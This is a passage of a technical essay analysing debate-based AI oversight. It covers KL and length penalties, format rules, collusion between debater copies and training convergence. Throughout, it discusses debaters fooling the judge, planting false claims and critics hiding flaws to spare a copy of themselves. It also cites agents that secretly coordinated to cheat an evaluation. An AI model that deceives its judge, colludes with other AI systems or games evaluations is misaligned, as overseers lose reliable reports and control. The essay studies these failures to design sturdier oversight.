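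With the KL penalty in the loss, A's choice of answer ignores the penalty on its later turns, and the intricate answer scores 0.08 higher than the other answer. With the penalty in the reward, summed over all of A's turns, the intricate answer is worth only 0.46, compared with 0.70 for the other. If A's reference policy gives each answer half the time, A gives the intricate one 69% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second. This drop could hurt honesty if the intricate answer is a correct proof that takes care to defend, or help if it is a lie that needs more lies to support it.

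The agent quantal response equilibrium corresponds to the loss version. In McKelvey and Palfrey's definition, a player weighs each option by its expected payoff in the game, without counting its own later penalties. Lang and colleagues include those penalties by subtracting the divergence at every remaining turn from their estimate of a reply's value.

Whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss also matters within a single message. Earlier calculations treated a reply as one choice with one penalty, which is correct when the penalty is in the reward. Suppose the critique that exposes A's flaw depends on two tokens in a row, each of which the reference model picks 10% of the time, so the reference makes the critique 1% of the time. At τ = 0.2, B makes it 41% of the time under a reward penalty. Under a loss penalty, the update to the first token ignores the penalty on the second, and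 B makes the critique 73% of the time. This lowers the value of A's flawed answer from 0.60 to 0.33.

Putting the penalty in the loss instead of the reward also weakens it against tricks that fool the judge. For example, a trick might raise a debater's share of the verdict by 0.4 and consist of ten tokens, each with a probability of one in four under the reference. The reference would write it about once in a million replies. At τ = 0.05, a debater at equilibrium would use it 0.3% of the time with the penalty in the reward and 99% of the time with the penalty in the loss. The debater would have to produce the trick during training before it could be reinforced, but after that a penalty in the loss would do little to stop it.

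Zhang and Ba recommend the loss version for training models to reason and to act as agents. They argue that the reward version doesn't help there, because the chains of thought are long and the rewards are reliable. Debaters may also write long chains of thought, but their reward comes from a judge who can be fooled, so only the point about length applies to debate.

The loss version is also easy to get wrong. Tang and Munos show that differentiating the sampled log-ratio gives a gradient that averages to zero. The debaters would then be playing the base game with added noise, whatever the value of τ. Another popular estimate, which GRPO uses, has the gradient of the swapped divergence, KL(ρ ‖ π). If we again treat the critique as a single choice, a critic with the swapped penalty would expose the flaw 77% of the time at τ = 0.2 and 43% at τ = 0.5, compared with 41% and 5% under the usual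 penalty. In the own-penalty form, the 43% exposure rate at τ = 0.5 is enough to make A prefer the sound answer, whereas the usual penalty would lead A to give the flawed one.

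## What do length penalties and format rules do to the game?

In a one-shot debate, a penalty per word leaves the game strategically zero-sum but changes which arguments earn the most reward. If honest arguments take more words than misleading ones, a large enough penalty gives misleading arguments the higher reward, and the debaters switch to them completely. Penalizing only the words beyond a set limit is safer, provided an honest argument fits within the limit.

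### When every word has a price

Suppose again that an honest argument gains 0.1 more from the judge than a misleading one, whatever the opponent does. The honest argument needs 150 words because it has to explain itself, while the misleading one needs only 50. The opponent's length penalty drops out, as before. At a price of λ per word, the net gain from honesty is

0.1 - (150 - 50)λ

This is positive if λ is below 0.001. Both debaters are therefore always honest below that value, as in the base game, and always mislead above it.

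A KL penalty can't do this. If the reference policy is honest 20% of the time, a KL penalty alone never pushes the honest share below 20% as long as honesty gains anything at all. A length penalty can push it to zero:

| Price per word | Honest share, length penalty only | Honest share, with a KL penalty of τ = 0.05 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65% |
| 0.0005 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.001 | Any share | 20% |
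| 0.002 | 0% | 3% |

With both penalties, the best-response formula gains a factor of exp(-λℓ/τ), where ℓ is the length of the reply. The debater behaves as if its reference policy gave more weight to short replies. Lowering τ strengthens this effect. At λ = 0.001 and τ = 0.05, 100 extra words make a reply 7 times less likely, and at τ = 0.025 they make it 55 times less likely. As τ goes to zero, the debaters approach the equilibrium of the length-penalized game, which may not be the honest one.

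A trainer normally sets one per-word penalty for all questions, but the threshold differs from question to question. If honesty still gains 0.1 but takes 300 extra words, the threshold falls to 0.00033 per word. A penalty that does no harm on most questions can therefore shift the equilibrium away from honesty on those where the honest case is hardest to explain.

### Judges that reward length

The reason to accept this risk is that many judges prefer longer arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters' ratings rose with the word count. In their earlier experiments, letting a debater revise its argument after criticism raised its win rate but also made the argument longer, so they couldn't tell whether the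 argument had improved.

Length bias depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared 50 responses with longer versions that added elaboration but no new facts. Three judge models preferred the longer versions, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the originals, at -0.12.

The evidence on human judges is weaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to name the culprit after reading an AI debate about a detective story. Making one side wordier shifted verdicts towards it by an estimated 11.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from -0.8 to 22.3. The wordier side also got an extra supporting reason, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of padding. The study used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so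 the estimate probably overstates the effect of typical padding.

Now add a third option to the example. A debater can pad its misleading argument to 350 words, which gains 0.25 over the 50-word version because the judge likes long arguments. The trainer can charge for every word or only for words beyond a limit of 150. At equilibrium, both debaters write:

| Charge per word | If every word counts | If only words beyond 150 count |
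|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Padded, misleading | Padded, misleading |
| 0.0009 | Honest | Honest |
| 0.0015 | Short, misleading | Honest |
| 0.005 | Short, misleading | Honest |

If the penalty applies to every word, honesty is the best choice only when the penalty is between 0.00075 and 0.001 per word, because the honest argument's extra 100 words gain 0.001 each and the next 200 words of padding gain only 0.00075 each. With a more gullible judge, there might be no such range. If the penalty applies only to excess words, any penalty above 0.00075 per word makes honesty the best choice, because the honest argument isn't penalized.

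However, a limit that is too low can favor the misleading argument again. With a limit of 100 words, the honest argument is 50 words too long, and a penalty above 0.002 per excess word makes the short misleading argument the best choice.

### Short claims and long rebuttals

A false claim made in one sentence often takes a paragraph to refute. So when debaters take turns under a length penalty, one debater can increase the other's penalty by making false claims.

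Say A can support its answer with a true claim or a false one of the same length. With the true claim, A wins 60% of the time whatever B says. With the false claim, A wins 80% of the time if B gives a standard 30-word reply, but only 30% if B writes a 150-word rebuttal. The rebuttal raises B's probability of winning by 0.5 and takes 120 extra words, so B writes it as long as the length penalty is below about 0.0042 per word.

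In the own-penalty form, A's payoff is just its share of the verdict, apart from its own length penalty, which is the same for both claims. In the zero-sum form, A also receives whatever B pays:

| Price per word | Does B rebut the false claim? | Own-penalty form: true claim | Own-penalty form: false claim | Zero-sum form: true claim | Zero-sum form: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
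| 0.003 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 0.005 | No | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

In the own-penalty form, A starts making the false claim when the penalty reaches 0.0042 per word, because B then stops rebutting it. In the zero-sum form, A starts at 0.0025. From there up to 0.0042, B refutes the claim every time and A loses 70% of the debates, but A still makes the claim because it gains more from B's length penalty than it loses in verdicts. If the rebuttal took 600 extra words, the thresholds would be 0.0008 for the own-penalty form and 0.0005 for the zero-sum form.

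A limit removes this incentive if the rebuttal fits within it, but not if A can make several false claims at once. Suppose each claim takes 20 words to make and 60 to refute, and both debaters have 150 words. A can make seven claims, but B can refute only two of them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had another reason not to penalize debaters for length. In their experiments with human debaters, the judge decided when to end the debate. If longer debates had lowered the debaters' scores, a debater who expected to lose would have had a reason to lose faster, perhaps by arguing badly.

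They applied the length penalty to the judge instead. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time it chose to continue the debate. Another round was worthwhile only if the judge expected it to raise that probability by about 3.5% of its current value, for example from 80% to 83%. Debaters still had to be efficient because the judge's patience was limited, but their own scores contained no length term. This doesn't carry over directly to training with a frozen AI judge, which isn't optimizing a score.

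### Four ways to enforce a rule

To enforce a word limit or a format, a trainer can subtract reward in proportion to the excess, replace the offender's whole reward with a fixed penalty, make violations impossible, or give the win to the other side. Kenton and colleagues used the first method for length and the second for format. Their length penalty applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to the opening solution.

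Suppose an overlong argument has 100 excess words and beats a short one 70% of the time, and that two arguments of the same kind split the verdict evenly. Each cell gives A's reward and then B's:

| Rule | Neither breaks it | Only A breaks it | Both break it | Constant sum? | Zero-sum incentives in a one-shot debate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
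| Charge of 0.003 per excess word | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Offender gets -1 | 0.5, 0.5 | -1, 0.3 | -1, -1 | No | Not in general |
| Hard cap | 0.5, 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Yes | Yes |
| Forfeit | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

Under every rule in the table, each debater does best by keeping to the limit, whatever the other does. Once the debaters have learned this, they stop violating the limit and their rewards return to u and 1 - u. They then play the same zero-sum game under the charge, the replacement or the forfeit as they would under the hard cap.

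This requires a large enough penalty. At 0.001 per excess word, a debater who writes an overlong argument loses 0.1 to the penalty but gains 0.2, so both debaters exceed the limit at equilibrium and each gets 0.4.

Replacing the whole reward causes trouble when debaters break the rule by accident. If an argument by A has a probability e of a formatting error, A's expected reward is

(1 - e)u - e = u - e(1 + u)

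The expected penalty, e(1 + u), isn't separable because it depends on u, and therefore on what B writes. An error lowers A's reward more in a debate A would otherwise have won. B still gains from persuading the judge when A's reward is already fixed at -1.

If A makes format errors at the same rate whatever it argues, a format rule only multiplies the verdict by one constant and subtracts another, which leaves every ranking unchanged. But if complicated arguments cause more errors than simple ones, the verdict has a different weight for each argument, and in general no single rescaling can undo that. The distortion is greatest early in training, when errors are common, and shrinks as they become rare.

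A forfeit keeps the sum constant even when debaters take turns, as long as the trainer has a constant-sum rule for debates in which both sides break the format. However, it hardly deters a debater who is already losing. Suppose the reference policy breaks the format 10% of the time, τ is 0.1, and the error doesn't affect the verdict. Under a forfeit rule, a debater with an even chance of winning would break the format in 0.07% of debates. One with a 5% chance would do so in 6%, because forfeiting lowers its expected reward by only 0.05. If the rule instead replaced the offender's reward with -1, the losing debater would break the format in about three debates in a million.

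Giving the opponent 2 whenever the offender gets -1 would keep the stronger deterrent and make the sum constant. But it would also increase the reward for provoking violations, for example by making so many claims that the other side exceeds its limit trying to answer them.

A hard length cap doesn't distort the rewards, because it adds no penalty, but the trainer has to decide what to do with messages that are too long. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words. The models often missed that target, so the researchers rejected arguments of fewer than 70 words or more than 150. They generated three candidates for each argument they needed, and if too few were valid, they used invalid ones and cut off any excess. A shortened argument is another move in the game, so the incentives remain zero-sum, but a debater that puts its main point last may have that point cut off.

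### Room to explain

A strict word limit can protect errors that take long to explain. If a flaw takes 200 words to explain and the critic has 150, the critic can assert the flaw but not demonstrate it. The judge then has little reason to believe the critic over the other debater, so the other debater gains by giving answers with such flaws. In their post about the project, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the word limits they needed to stop their critic from exploiting the judge might also have prevented substantive critiques, letting subtle flaws go unnoticed.

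Evidence on how long answers should be for a judge to decide well is mixed. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), most of the small AI judges were least likely to be confidently wrong when answers were 90 to 120 words long. One suggested explanation is that answers of 30 to 60 words leave out necessary detail, while those of 200 or more overwhelm the judge with rhetoric. But above 120 words, Mistral 7B became easier to mislead again, while Phi-4 14B stayed about the same.

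Khan and colleagues found little sign that human judges need short arguments. One of their experiments compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with ones of 300 to 350. Across all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, human judges who only read the debate were right 86% to 92% of the time. In a survey of the judges, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% said length made no difference. These judges had not read the story under debate, so a longer argument could show them more of the evidence.

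There is also some evidence that allowing longer debates helps little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed the rebuttal rounds from debates about programming problems and visual puzzles, and the judges did no measurably worse. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. But the models tested were not being trained on the debates. In training, the possibility of a rebuttal may deter a debater from making a false claim even if nobody ever writes one, and a length limit too short for that rebuttal removes the deterrent.

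A trainer could therefore start with a judge that doesn't reward padding, such as Claude in *Judging the Judges*. The length limit could then be less strict, which would give the critic more room to explain a subtle error.

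## Do the penalties give the debaters a reason to cooperate?

Penalties on each debater's own behaviour give the debaters a common interest in holding back, because both would keep more reward if both did so. Neither can act on that interest in a single debate, since a debater who holds back alone loses more often. A penalty applied to both debaters when the debate turns out badly is more dangerous, because it can make silence the critic's best move even in a single debate.

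### Penalties for a shared outcome

The standard worry about a debate that isn't zero-sum is collusion. Kovařík and Carey warned that the debaters then have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. In a 2020 example from Kovařík, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the other side's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if an inconclusive debate counts as a loss for both sides.

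Suppose each side wins half the time if B keeps quiet. If B speaks up, the judge is confused in 10% of debates, and B wins 55% of the rest. If confusion counts as a draw worth 0.5, B earns 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 by speaking up. If it counts as a loss for both sides, B earns 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, slightly less than the 0.5 it earns by keeping quiet.

The second rule in effect charges both debaters a penalty J, equal to half the probability of an inconclusive debate. J depends on whether A's proposal has a murky flaw and also on whether B brings it up. It is therefore not separable, and the proof that one-shot penalties leave the game strategically zero-sum no longer applies. Crediting each debater with the other's penalty makes the difference plain:

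Z_A = u - J + J = u

Both pay the same amount, so the credit wipes out the penalty and restores the base game, in which B speaks up.

Kovařík also expected problems from rewarding both debaters when both propose good solutions. He thought any departure from fully opposed rewards would probably make debaters weigh exposing flaws against keeping their combined reward high. That claim is too strong for separable penalties, because B isn't rewarded for the combined total and so has no reason to spare A a penalty.

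A common interest isn't bad in itself. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes a deliberately non-zero-sum debate in which both sides aim to reduce uncertainty about the right answer, for example by supplying evidence the other has missed. KL and length penalties, by contrast, give debaters a common interest only in sounding like the reference model and writing little.

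### How much the debaters could save

The verdict cancels out when the two debaters' rewards are added, so the most they can jointly gain by returning to the reference policy is the total KL penalty they would otherwise incur. In a one-shot debate with equal coefficients, this total is at most ε, the exploitability of the two reference policies, by the inequality derived earlier from Kubicek and colleagues' argument.

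In the example where honesty gains 0.1 and the reference is honest 20% of the time, ε is 0.16, and the actual totals are smaller:

| τ | Honest share at equilibrium | KL penalties, both debaters together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.032 |
| 0.03 | 88% | 0.064 |
| 0.05 | 65% | 0.047 |
| 0.2 | 29% | 0.010 |

When τ is small, the debaters move a long way but pay little per nat. When it is large, they hardly move.

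Length penalties can create a bigger common interest. At 0.001 per word, two debaters who each write 150 words lose a combined 0.3 in reward, and their joint reward is highest when both write nothing. If the penalty applies only to words beyond a limit, the common interest disappears once both debaters stay within it.

A critic whose threat to point out flaws keeps the answers sound may also have no penalty to avoid by cooperating. In the rare-critique example at τ = 0.1, under the own-penalty form, A answers soundly and B incurs no penalty. The debaters' rewards already add up to 1, so if B agreed to overlook flaws, A would gain only what B lost.

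### A prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each debater can keep the reference model's style or optimize its style for the judge. Optimizing costs 0.1 in KL penalties and raises a debater's share of the verdict by 0.2 against an opponent who hasn't done it. If both optimize, they split the verdict evenly again. A's reward comes first:

| | B keeps the reference style | B optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the reference style | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.6 |
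| A optimizes | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each debater earns 0.1 more by optimizing, whatever the other does. Both therefore optimize and get 0.4, though both would get 0.5 by staying at the reference. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in one-shot play its only equilibrium is for both to optimize. The debaters would gain by colluding to stay at the reference, but they have no way to enforce that agreement.

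In the zero-sum form, the debaters have nothing to gain by cooperating, because they already get 0.5 each when both optimize. This is an advantage of the credit, but in multi-turn debates the credit also gives each debater an incentive to provoke replies that incur large penalties.

Repetition can change the outcome. Say the same two debaters meet again and again, and each values the next debate's reward at δ times the current one's, where δ is the discount factor. Both follow a "grim trigger" strategy: keep the reference style until the other side optimizes, then optimize forever. Staying restrained earns 0.5 in every debate. Breaking the truce earns 0.6 once and 0.4 ever after. Restraint is worthwhile if

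0.5/(1 - δ) ≥ 0.6 + 0.4δ/(1 - δ)

Multiplying by 1 - δ gives 0.5 ≥ 0.6 - 0.2δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

"Pavlov", a more forgiving strategy, can't sustain cooperation with these payoffs. A player using it cooperates if both sides did the same thing last time and defects otherwise, so a defection leads to one round of punishment. Defecting gains 0.1 now and loses 0.1 in the next debate, which doesn't deter a player with δ below 1. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that simple learners playing against themselves can move from constant defection to Pavlov, but the proof requires Pavlov to be an equilibrium, which it isn't with these payoffs.

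Debate training as usually described doesn't repeat in this sense. Each debate starts with a new question, the debaters have no record of who optimized last time, and the trainer doesn't add one debate's reward to another's. The turns within a debate could serve as rounds, but if the debaters know which turn is last, they have no reason for restraint in that turn, so they have none in the turn before it, and so on back to the first. If the judge decides when to stop, as in the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, nobody knows in advance which turn will be last. The probability of another turn then serves as δ, at least if each turn contributes separately to the verdict.

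Even when repeated play makes cooperation possible, training often doesn't produce it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-weight models by self-play in three repeated dilemmas, rewarding each player for its own points, and all of the models ended up playing greedily.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for small networks playing 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. The agents played half their games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which. They learned to adapt to their opponent during a game, which made them open to pressure from each other, and they ended up cooperating. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that knew whom they faced, ended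 up defecting.

Training a debater against varied opponents to make it more robust might therefore also make cooperation easier to learn. I think this is only weak evidence about debate, though, because these agents could see and respond to each other's moves for 100 rounds. Also, when Piche and colleagues added a pool of the model's earlier versions as opponents, greedy play still prevailed.

### Copies and shared weights

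Irving and colleagues proposed training by self-play, so a debater normally faces a copy of itself, which could also lead to restraint. Suppose a debater believes that if it changes its style, its copy will make the same change with probability b. Starting from mutual restraint, it expects to earn 0.4b + 0.6(1 - b) = 0.6 - 0.2b by optimizing. This is the same expression as before with b in place of δ, so restraint looks better once b exceeds one half.

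Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold for their prisoner's dilemma in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* and test whether language models reason this way. They told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100%. Six went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Some models cooperated even when the similarity score came from coin tosses. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against users.

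Those models had the payoffs in their prompts. A debater's prompt normally doesn't mention the KL penalty, so the debater would have to learn restraint in training, where the details of the reward matter.

Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the two sides optimize. A's expected reward is

0.5 + 0.1p_A - 0.2p_B

Using one network for both sides doesn't by itself make the debaters cooperate. In that case p_A and p_B are the same number p, and each side earns 0.5 - 0.1p, so the network would do best never to optimize. But ordinary training adjusts A's words according to A's reward and B's words according to B's, treating the opponent's behavior as fixed. Each side's reward then rises by 0.1 per unit of its own probability of optimizing, so both updates push p up.

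Pooling the rewards would give the debaters a reason to cooperate. If the trainer applied the sum, 1 - 0.1p_A - 0.1p_B, to every word in the transcript, both updates would push p down. The verdict would cancel out of the sum, however, so the model would learn nothing about winning. Piche and colleagues found that in a coin negotiation game, models trained on separate rewards earned 27.5 per round against themselves, while models trained on the summed reward earned 49.9. Penalizing both debaters for a bad outcome is a partial step towards pooling.

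*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training on the payoffs in the table above, shifted and multiplied by ten. The trainers told the model, Kimi K2.6, in each prompt that the other player had the same weights. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers and graded each by its average score against the other 15. If eight of them cooperate, each answer that cooperates averages -0.07 and each that defects averages 1.07. Training reinforces answers that beat the group's average, so it favours defection even though every answer comes from the same model. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to endorse causal decision theory, the view that an agent should consider only what its choice causes, not what the choice reveals about its copies.

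Selection between models can undo this. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), agents played a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move and learned only from the immediate reward. Agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method learned to defect, but they often cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth. Three of five runs with another method, Q-learning, also settled at 80 to 90% cooperation.

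A debate developer could make the same mistake by choosing between saved versions of a model based on their average self-play reward. In self-play, a restrained version scores 0.5 and an optimized one 0.4, but when both face the same opponents, the optimized version scores 0.1 higher than the restrained one.

### Habits from other training

The reply to the worry about collusion is that debaters don't negotiate, and if training rewards each one only for its own debate, it pushes them towards defection. The counterargument is that a model can acquire goals beyond the current reward during training, and might go easy on a copy of itself for the copy's sake.

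Such goals could also come from outside debate training. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that developers already train agents to work together on large coding tasks, and that the habit will carry over to settings where nobody wants it. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat in an evaluation. Some agents gave up their own score for the group, although *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* leaves open whether they were weighing the group's benefit or following other agents' instructions.

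A KL penalty can preserve a habit of going easy on the opponent, though it doesn't create one. Suppose the reference model goes easy on its opponent 90% of the time, and attacking would gain 0.1 from the judge. By the best-response formula, the odds of attacking are (0.1/0.9) × exp(0.1/τ). The trained debater still goes easy 55% of the time at τ = 0.05, and 6% of the time at τ = 0.02. The debaters don't need to agree to this for it to happen.

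### When restraint would hurt

If optimization only makes arguments more persuasive, and not more informative, the judge loses nothing when both debaters stop optimizing. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* lists fake evidence and overconfident claims among the failures seen in debate transcripts, and cooperation that ended these would help the judge. The paper also lists debaters nearly copying each other's arguments, which might get worse if both stayed close to the same reference policy.

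In the earlier example with a trick that fools the judge, the effect of cooperation on honesty depends on what the debaters would give up by returning to the reference, which is honest 20% of the time. At τ = 0.05, the debaters are honest 64% of the time, and each incurs a KL penalty of 0.027. Returning to the reference would remove that penalty but cut honesty to 20%. At τ = 0.02, the debaters almost always use the trick, and each incurs a penalty of 0.28. Returning to the reference would then remove the penalty and raise honesty from almost zero to 20%.

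The worst case is a critic that stops looking for errors, because the judge may have no other way to learn of them. A developer could test for this by planting errors in answers and checking whether the critic reports fewer of them when it believes a copy of itself wrote the answer.

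## Does training reach the regularized equilibrium, and can it return to the original one?

In a one-shot debate, standard learning rules can make both debaters cycle around an equilibrium without reaching it. Adding a KL penalty lets suitable rules converge, but to the equilibrium of the penalized game. A trainer can then return to the original game's equilibrium by shrinking the penalty or repeatedly updating the reference policy, but both methods also remove the penalty's protection against tricks that fool the judge.

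### Why self-play goes round in circles

Training may circle the equilibrium instead of reaching it whenever the equilibrium requires debaters to be unpredictable. For example, A might hide a flaw in one of two steps when B has room to check only one. If A always picked the same step, B would always check it.

Perolat and colleagues use a biased version of matching pennies to illustrate the problem. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first gets 1 if both choose heads, 10 if both choose tails and -1 if they differ, and the second gets the negative of that amount. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 11/13, or about 85%.

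Suppose the second player chooses heads more than 85% of the time. The first player then does better with heads and learns to choose it more often. Once the first player passes 85%, the second does better with tails and starts to switch. When the second player drops below 85%, the first starts switching to tails too. Once the first falls below 85%, the second moves back toward heads, and the cycle repeats.

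Perolat and colleagues study a rule under which each player adds up what each option would have earned so far and favours the options with the highest totals. In continuous time, the players' total KL divergence from the equilibrium to their current strategies stays constant in this game, so they get no closer to it. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) note in *COMAL* that with steps of finite size, the players' latest strategies diverge.

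The average of each player's strategies over the whole run converges to the equilibrium. A developer could in principle use that average by saving every version of a debater and drawing one at random for each debate, but this means storing and serving all of them. Developers want last-iterate convergence, where the final policy approaches the equilibrium.

A KL penalty provides this. In continuous time, the divergence from the penalized equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as exp(-τt). Perolat and colleagues plot the game with penalty weights of 0.5, 1 and 10. If the reference is a fair coin, the penalized equilibria are:

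| Penalty weight | First player chooses heads | Second player chooses heads | Exploitability | Time to halve the divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 0 | Never halves |
| 0.5 | 77% | 89% | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 68% | 90% | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 43% | 63% | 3.2 | 0.07 |

A heavier penalty speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further from the original one. The payoffs here span 11 points, so a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a τ of about 0.045 when the verdict runs from 0 to 1. At weights of 0.5 and 1, the second player chooses heads more often than in the base game to exploit the first player's extra tails, so the penalty doesn't simply pull both players towards the coin.

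### Two update rules

Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced, adds a second KL term that limits how far a policy can move in one step. Let q_t(y) be the average payoff of reply y against the opponent's current policy. Each debater's next policy maximizes

average of q_t - τ KL(π ‖ ρ) - (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t)

where η is the step size. The reference ρ is the "magnet", and the solution is

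π_(t+1)(y) is proportional to [π_t(y) ρ(y)^(ητ) exp(η q_t(y))]^(1/(1+ητ))

If the policy stops changing, the rule reduces to ρ(y) exp(q(y)/τ), the best response from before. Sokota and colleagues prove that if η is at most τ (for verdicts between 0 and 1), the divergence from the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ at every step. Without the penalty, this guarantee disappears, and the version of the rule that uses Euclidean distance is known to cycle or diverge at any step size.

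Extragradient methods deal with the chase more directly. Each debater first computes a trial update against the opponent's current policy. It then goes back to where it was and makes the real update against the opponent's trial policy, so it responds to where the opponent is heading:

trial(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1-ητ) ρ(y)^(ητ) exp(η q_t(y))

π_(t+1)(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1-ητ) ρ(y)^(ητ) exp(η q_trial(y))

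where q_trial is the average payoff against the opponent's trial policy. Cen and colleagues analyse this rule for entropy bonuses, where ρ is uniform. They prove that the divergence is multiplied by at most 1 - ητ at each step, with η as large as 1/(τ + 2). A similar result holds if the two players have different coefficients, with the smaller one setting the speed.

These bounds give the number of steps that guarantee a hundredfold reduction in divergence:

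| τ | Magnetic mirror descent | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 463 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 1,845 | 187 |
| 0.01 | 46,000 | 924 |

An extragradient step takes about twice as much computation because it needs payoffs against two policies. The method still has a clear advantage at small τ, because the number of steps it needs grows as 1/τ rather than 1/τ².

Both results assume that each debater knows the exact average payoff of every possible reply and can adjust each reply's probability separately. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) allows for noisy estimates, but the noise leaves some error that never goes away. The method's step size must also be smaller than 1/(2N), where N is the number of possible replies. N is so large for text that the guaranteed progress per step is practically zero.

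The method still did well in practice. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with it for ten passes through the data beat its starting model 77% of the time, compared with at most 73% for models trained with the alternatives. The same preference model supplied the training signal and judged these comparisons, so we can't tell from the win rates whether the trained model had learned to exploit its errors.

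Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, had less success with extragradient updates, which were not enough to stabilize training in their test on a small synthetic game played by neural networks. They also proved that plain self-play converges for neural networks under certain conditions, including a large enough KL coefficient. They don't know whether the large coefficient is necessary, but with small coefficients they saw training get worse before it got better.

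### Which games the guarantees cover

The proofs for these rules rely on the game being zero-sum or, more generally, monotone. To see what Perolat and colleagues mean by monotone, take any two strategies for each debater, a and a' for A and b and b' for B. Let S be the sum of the two debaters' rewards. The game is monotone if

S(a, b) + S(a', b') ≤ S(a, b') + S(a', b)

for every choice of strategies. Since we can swap the labels a and a', which reverses the inequality, a two-player game is monotone only if the two sides are always equal. This is the earlier row-plus-column test for strategically zero-sum games, applied to whole strategies. One-shot debate with separable penalties passes it, so the convergence results carry over to the own-penalty form.

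Multi-turn debate in the own-penalty form fails the test. In the rare-critique example at τ = 0.2, A's answer is either flawed or not, and the critic B either stays at its reference or exposes every flawed answer. The rewards sum to 1 in three of the four combinations. When A's answer is flawed and B always exposes it, B's penalty is 0.2 × ln 100, or 0.92, so the rewards sum to 0.08. The sums on one diagonal therefore add up to 1.08, and those on the other add up to 2.

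Sokota and colleagues define monotone in terms of gradients, so a strong penalty on each player's own strategy can compensate for some mismatch of this kind. But a stronger penalty doesn't make the example monotone if both debaters have the same τ, because raising τ increases the mismatch as fast as it increases the stabilizing effect.

Perolat and colleagues prove convergence in games with turns for both of their reward transformations, the one that credits the opponent and the one that divides by the opponent's probability of reaching the position. Ordinary debate training uses neither. Sokota and colleagues apply magnetic mirror descent separately at each decision point, as a debate trainer would, but their evidence that this version converges comes from experiments on small games, not a proof.

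Failing the test doesn't mean training will cycle. If the debaters alternate and see everything written so far, their policies can settle in backward-induction order, starting with the last speaker. As long as the KL penalties keep every position reachable, magnetic mirror descent at each position should converge whatever form the penalties take.

Like the earlier argument for a single equilibrium, this one can fail if both debaters write at the same time. It also assumes that training at one position doesn't change the policy at other positions, which isn't true of a neural network.

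*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) gives guarantees for some general-sum games too. It uses the own-penalty form in games that are close to potential games, in which a single function rises whenever a player improves its own reward. Matching pennies is far from a potential game, because each player's improvement gives the other a reason to switch. Debates in which a critic has to guess where the flaw is are also far from potential games.

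### What average play can guarantee

A debater's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best fixed strategy throughout. If both debaters' average regret is close to zero, the frequencies with which they played each pair of strategies are close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, even if their policies keep changing. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over pairs of strategies from which neither debater would gain by committing to one fixed strategy in advance.

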